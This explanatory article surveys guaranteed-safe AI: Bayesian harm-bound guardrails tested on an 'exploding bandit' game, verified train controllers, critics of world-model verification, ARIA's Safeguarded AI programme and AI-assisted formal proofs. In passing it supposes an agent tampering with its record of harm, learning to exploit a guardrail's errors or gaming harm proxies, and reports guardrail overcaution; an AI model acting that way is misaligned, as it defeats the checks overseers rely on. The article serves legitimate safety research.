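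A longer list of theories requires more evidence. To drop a false theory that started with the same prior as the true one, the data must be about 1/(δ × prior) times as likely under the true theory as under the false one. For four theories and δ = 10⁻⁷, that is about 17.5 units on the logarithmic scale used for the worn device. If writing down the true theory takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and each choice halves the prior, the requirement rises to about 709 units. Some false theories never drop out, because they agree with the true one about everything observable and differ only about harm. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem.

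The simpler version for independent data uses the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. It needs no α, but it holds only once there is enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average reward of each action, so there are 1,024 theories, all with equal priors. The agent prefers actions with high expected rewards, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode. They ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails, which block actions whose estimated risk is too high.

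With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Since each theory's prior is 1/1,024, the theorem gives no useful guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and 99% confidence requires an α below 0.00001. The guarantee therefore applies only towards the end of the range where the guardrail blocks almost everything. For larger values of α, the bound still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. A guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

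The bound also applies to one action at a time. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

### How it compares with hard parameter bounds

Both methods rule out possibilities that the data contradict and guard against the worst of those that remain, with a small chance of ruling out the truth. The train's theorem covers a whole journey, but the Bayesian bound has no invariant linking one action to the next. To limit the risk of a series of actions, a designer would have to define harm over the whole series or track that risk separately.

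The train also has a fallback that the proof guarantees. In the bandit game, the episode ends when the guardrail rejects every action, but that isn't possible for a moving vehicle.

A safe train stays within its invariant as its knowledge improves. In the Bayesian system, new data can make a discarded theory plausible again, so an action that was acceptable yesterday may no longer be acceptable today, possibly after the agent has committed itself. The Bayesian system also has more to compute while it runs, because it must search its theories for a cautious one before every action, while the train's controller evaluates one inequality per cycle. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate this search with neural networks. They leave open how to correct for the networks' errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors.

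In return, the Bayesian method can handle differences that no numerical bound describes. For example, an agent might tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" make identical predictions until the first tampering, so data can't separate them before then. If α is small enough, both theories stay on the list. The guardrail can then block the first attempt, provided the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

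### The case against, and the replies

Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that software couldn't get accurate enough data about initial conditions even if such rules existed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker focuses on biology. He compares the knowledge required to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown.

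Writing the specification is just as hard. A proof can show that a program never overruns its own memory, but proving that it never damages other people's software would require a model of that software, including bugs nobody has found. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that safety by specification has theoretical limits as well as practical ones, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, as Feng and colleagues do by banning loops and unknown functions from their controllers.

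Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated many of these objections, and their replies vary in strength.

A world model can include its own uncertainty, as in the adaptive train, but this helps only if the remaining uncertainty is narrow enough to leave the agent something useful to do.

**Dangerous AI would show at most that accurate prediction is possible, not that a safety proof is.** Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which requires an accurate model of the world. That model might be a network that nobody can audit. A safety proof also has to cover every route to harm, while a plan needs only one route that works.

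**Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world.** A world model makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true or the resulting bound tight.

They also expect AI to help write specifications, by suggesting new ones and finding cases where two candidates give different results. They concede that "harm" is vague and that measurable substitutes for it tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them.

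Another defence is that we can prove things about the algorithms that learned systems use. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm from a neural network trained to add numbers, rewrote it in Python, and proved in the verification language Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. The method gets around the network's opacity, but on a task where everyone already agrees what a correct answer is.

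The critics are more convincing about agents that act freely in the open world. Nobody has produced a family of models for such an agent that plausibly contains the real world and still lets the agent do useful work. The critics' objections don't apply to systems whose relevant surroundings are simple or man-made.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has tried to put these ideas into practice through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched in 2024. In the original plan, powerful AI would act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs against a world model. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees.

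In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part of the plan. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the required capabilities. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

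ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications, such as energy networks and clinical trials, but allowed the first-phase projects to finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one reason was that AI with dangerous uses had become openly available, which the original plan had assumed would not happen. ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

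ARIA lists 22 theory projects meant to produce a common language for models, specifications and certificates. Ammann wants this language to cover discrete, continuous and random behaviour, and to express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. If the projects succeed, engineers could describe the train's unknown constants, its sensor noise and a dispatcher's possible behaviours in one model.

Most of the results so far are preparatory. A supply-chain team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. ARIA's programme page doesn't present a working gatekeeper or an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA attributes its change of course to the speed of AI progress and doesn't concede the critics' argument about modelling. But the programme has moved towards software, where models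 are much easier to write.

### Cheaper proofs and the same assumptions

Proofs about software used to take a huge amount of work. Ammann's 2026 letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters) gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, a rate of roughly 340 lines per person per year.

AI has made it practical to formally verify much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Earlier in 2026, according to Ammann's letter, a team used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib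 into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

A small checking program still rejects every faulty proof, but it cannot detect a bad specification. The zlib theorem, for example, would also be true of a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

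Proving was never the largest part of the work on the adaptive shields. An AI that did all the proving would save an expert only about five hours across all of Feng and colleagues' case studies. The AI couldn't prove that the slope of a real track changes by no more than k per metre, because that is an empirical fact about the track.

Families are easier to compare when proofs take little effort to produce. Engineers could have an AI attempt the same safety claim under dozens of different assumptions, and see which ones are necessary and how far each can be relaxed. If brakes turned out to wear faster than expected, a new proof could be ready within hours. Comparing proofs this way would show when a family is larger or smaller than the proof requires, but someone would still have to find out whether the real system belongs to it.

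### Tasks that already fit

A task suits the method if engineers can define harm in terms of quantities they can model, give independent grounds for the limits on the unknowns, and name a safe fallback. Software often meets these conditions unusually well because the code supplies most of the model and the family can consist of all possible inputs.

| Task | Status | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
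| Keeping a train or aircraft clear of obstacles | Proved for models | Motion outside the assumed limits |
| Flight-control software | Built for a manned helicopter, and withstood attacks by expert testers | Attacks outside the threat model |
| Compression and decompression | Proved for zlib in Lean | Hardware faults |
| Preventing login without valid credentials | Proposed | Stolen credentials |
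| Limiting where or how long an AI chip can run | Proposed | Chips without the mechanism |
| Refusing to synthesise listed DNA sequences | Proposed | Harmful sequences not on the list |

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the three proposed tasks as low-hanging fruit. For the DNA synthesiser, what engineers need to model depends on how the specification is worded. To prove that the machine never produces any sequence from a fixed list, they need a model of the machine and its software. In the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an agent that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. That requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, the kind of biological knowledge that critics say nobody has.
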